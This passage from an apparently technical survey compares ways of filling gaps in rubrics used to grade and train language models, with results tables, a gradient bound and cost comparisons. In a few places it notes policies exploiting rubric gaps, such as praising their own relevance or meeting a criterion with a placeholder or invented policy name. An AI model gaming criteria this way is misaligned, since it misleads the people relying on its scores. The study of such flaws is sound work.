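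People wrote the original criteria in the main experiments, so the results show how well the method fills gaps in human-written rubrics. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often a model judge preferred its answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Criteria used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
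|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With criteria from pairs, original model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better than examining single answers, probably because a difference between two answers points to something specific. It improved on the human-written rubric by up to 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points after the correction for length. With that correction, the fixed requirements, taken from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, did about as well as one of the two pairwise versions. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, both pairwise versions scored higher than the fixed requirements (55.7% and 56.5% against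 53.8%).

Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to add criteria during training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the training update from a complete rubric, $g_R$ is the update from the actual rubric, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The more weight is missing, the further the actual update can be from the complete rubric's update. The result assumes that every criterion in the rubric is valid, so it doesn't cover criteria that o3-mini gets wrong.

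The policy's answers give the generator new information and can reveal habits that nobody predicted, such as opening by praising the answer's own relevance. o3-mini still has to identify which differences matter. It can easily write a criterion if one answer to the mould question warns against mixing bleach with ammonia and the other doesn't, but a comparison shows no difference if both recommend the mixture. Using the original model as the control, rather than the previous policy, should help with faults that appear gradually, because the previous policy is likely to share them.

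### When two answers look equally good

A comparison can also find no difference in quality. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, treat this as a sign that the prompt is too easy. At the start of each pass through the training data, a tutor model compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If it can't tell which is better, it adds a new requirement to the prompt, along with criteria for checking whether answers meet it.

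In one example, the user wants a friendly email telling an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days. All the policy model's answers scored 100 on the original rubric. The tutor then added a criterion requiring the email to name the company policy, which the user hadn't done, and the average fell to 92.5. An answer that inserted the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" received full marks, and a model could also have met the requirement by inventing a name. The new criterion made the answers easier to tell apart, but it didn't uncover anything the original rubric should have checked.

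The same study includes a comparison method that does look for missing criteria. It keeps the prompt unchanged and adds criteria aimed at weaknesses in the policy's current answers. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, with Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. The policy's average score on three instruction-following benchmarks was 50.51 with fixed rubrics, 51.04 with the added criteria and 51.96 with the tutor.

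Each figure comes from a single training run, so the half-point gain from added criteria could be due to chance. The tutor's larger gain remained when a different model judged the benchmarks. However, these benchmarks test whether a model can meet many requirements at once, which is what adding requirements to prompts would train it to do.

### Pooling several generators

RubricHub merges rubric drafts from several models, so one model can supply a criterion that another missed. To measure what this adds, Li and colleagues added the steps of their method one at a time and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the rubrics from each version. The table shows that model's scores on two medical benchmarks.

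| Step added | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Writing principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Harder criteria from comparing two strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Pooling added 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other, no more than either of the other steps. This gain may not come from using different models, because the table has no version that pools several drafts from GPT-5.1 alone. Rubricon's merged rubrics show that repeated drafts from one model can also help.

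Pooling criteria from several models gives each model access to knowledge it may lack. But a criterion that only one model proposed could look like a mistake and be dropped when the lists are merged. Pooling also cannot supply a criterion that every model omits, and strong models tend to make similar errors.

Li and colleagues also deliberately left out penalties. The trained model scored 63.2 on HealthBench with penalties and 66.2 without them, a difference they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. A penalty for recommending bleach with ammonia would therefore have to become a positive requirement, such as a warning against the mixture. An answer could meet that requirement and still recommend the two products together elsewhere.

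### People who read the rubric, and people who read the answers

Experts can supply knowledge that no model in the process has. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and they expect this to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch. They didn't measure the time saved or how many omissions reviewers notice. A reviewer may also settle for what the draft already contains, as Sharma and colleagues feared. The expert could guard against this with little effort by writing down the essential points before reading the draft.

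Material that experts have already written is hard to turn into good criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare sample answers with an expert's reference answer and turn the flaws it found into criteria. The new criteria required the expert's particular choices, so they could penalise a different answer that was just as good.

Even experts may not know all their criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who used language models in their products. The participants worked with EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria that the user can edit, delete or add to. The user then marks sample outputs as good or bad while the tool writes several versions of each check, either as code or as a prompt for a judge. EvalGen picks the versions that best match the user's marks.

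In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some went back and changed earlier grades. This happened even when they had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. The researchers call this change in criteria "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before judging outputs.

The study had nine participants and one set task, so it can't show how common or large the drift is. It also can't show that the later criteria were better, since people may be influenced by the last few outputs they read. But if drift is common, expert rubrics written before anyone sees an answer will also lack some criteria, and comparing a generated rubric with the expert ones won't reveal those gaps.

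EvalGen's final report shows how many of the outputs the user rejected also fail the chosen checks. A rejected output that passes every check points to a missing criterion or a badly written check. This method relies on the user, rather than a model, to recognise the fault, so it can only find faults that appear in outputs the user reads.

### Costs and remaining omissions

The studies measure preference accuracy, rank correlation or the scores of trained models, which show only indirectly how many omissions each method finds. The last column of this table is therefore based on how the methods work, not on counts of omissions found. A more direct test would be to remove an important criterion from an expert rubric and check whether the method restores it.

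| Method | Main cost | Omissions likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per task | Faults the model doesn't recognise |
| Rubricon | About 2,500 verdicts per task to compare the drafts, plus the later steps | Faults the model doesn't recognise, and criteria lost in pruning |
| Online elicitation | Eight comparisons each time a prompt comes up, plus a rubric to start from | Faults that both answers share |
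| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 15% more training time | Faults in the original task that both answers share |
| Pooling generators | A draft from each model, plus merging | Faults that every model overlooks, and criteria lost in merging |
| Expert review | Specialist time for every rubric | Points the expert forgets or doesn't know |
| Grading outputs by hand | Human time, and regrading when the criteria change | Faults that don't appear in the sample |

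The figure for Rubricon comes from 103 draft criteria, eight sample answers and three verdicts on each. Online elicitation would need about 36,000 comparisons for three passes through the 1,500 general prompts that Rezaei and colleagues used. RubricArmor's compute use rises quickly for three rounds and then levels off, because more than half of the tasks stop after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. Many of its rubrics therefore probably come out unchanged after several failed attacks.

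Because the methods apply at different stages, a developer can combine them. Automated probing before training can deal with many oversights and is inexpensive enough to use on every task. Specialists' time is better spent reviewing a sample of the policy's highest-scoring answers, taken at intervals during training. Training reinforces those answers, and any serious fault in them is one the rubric has not penalised enough.
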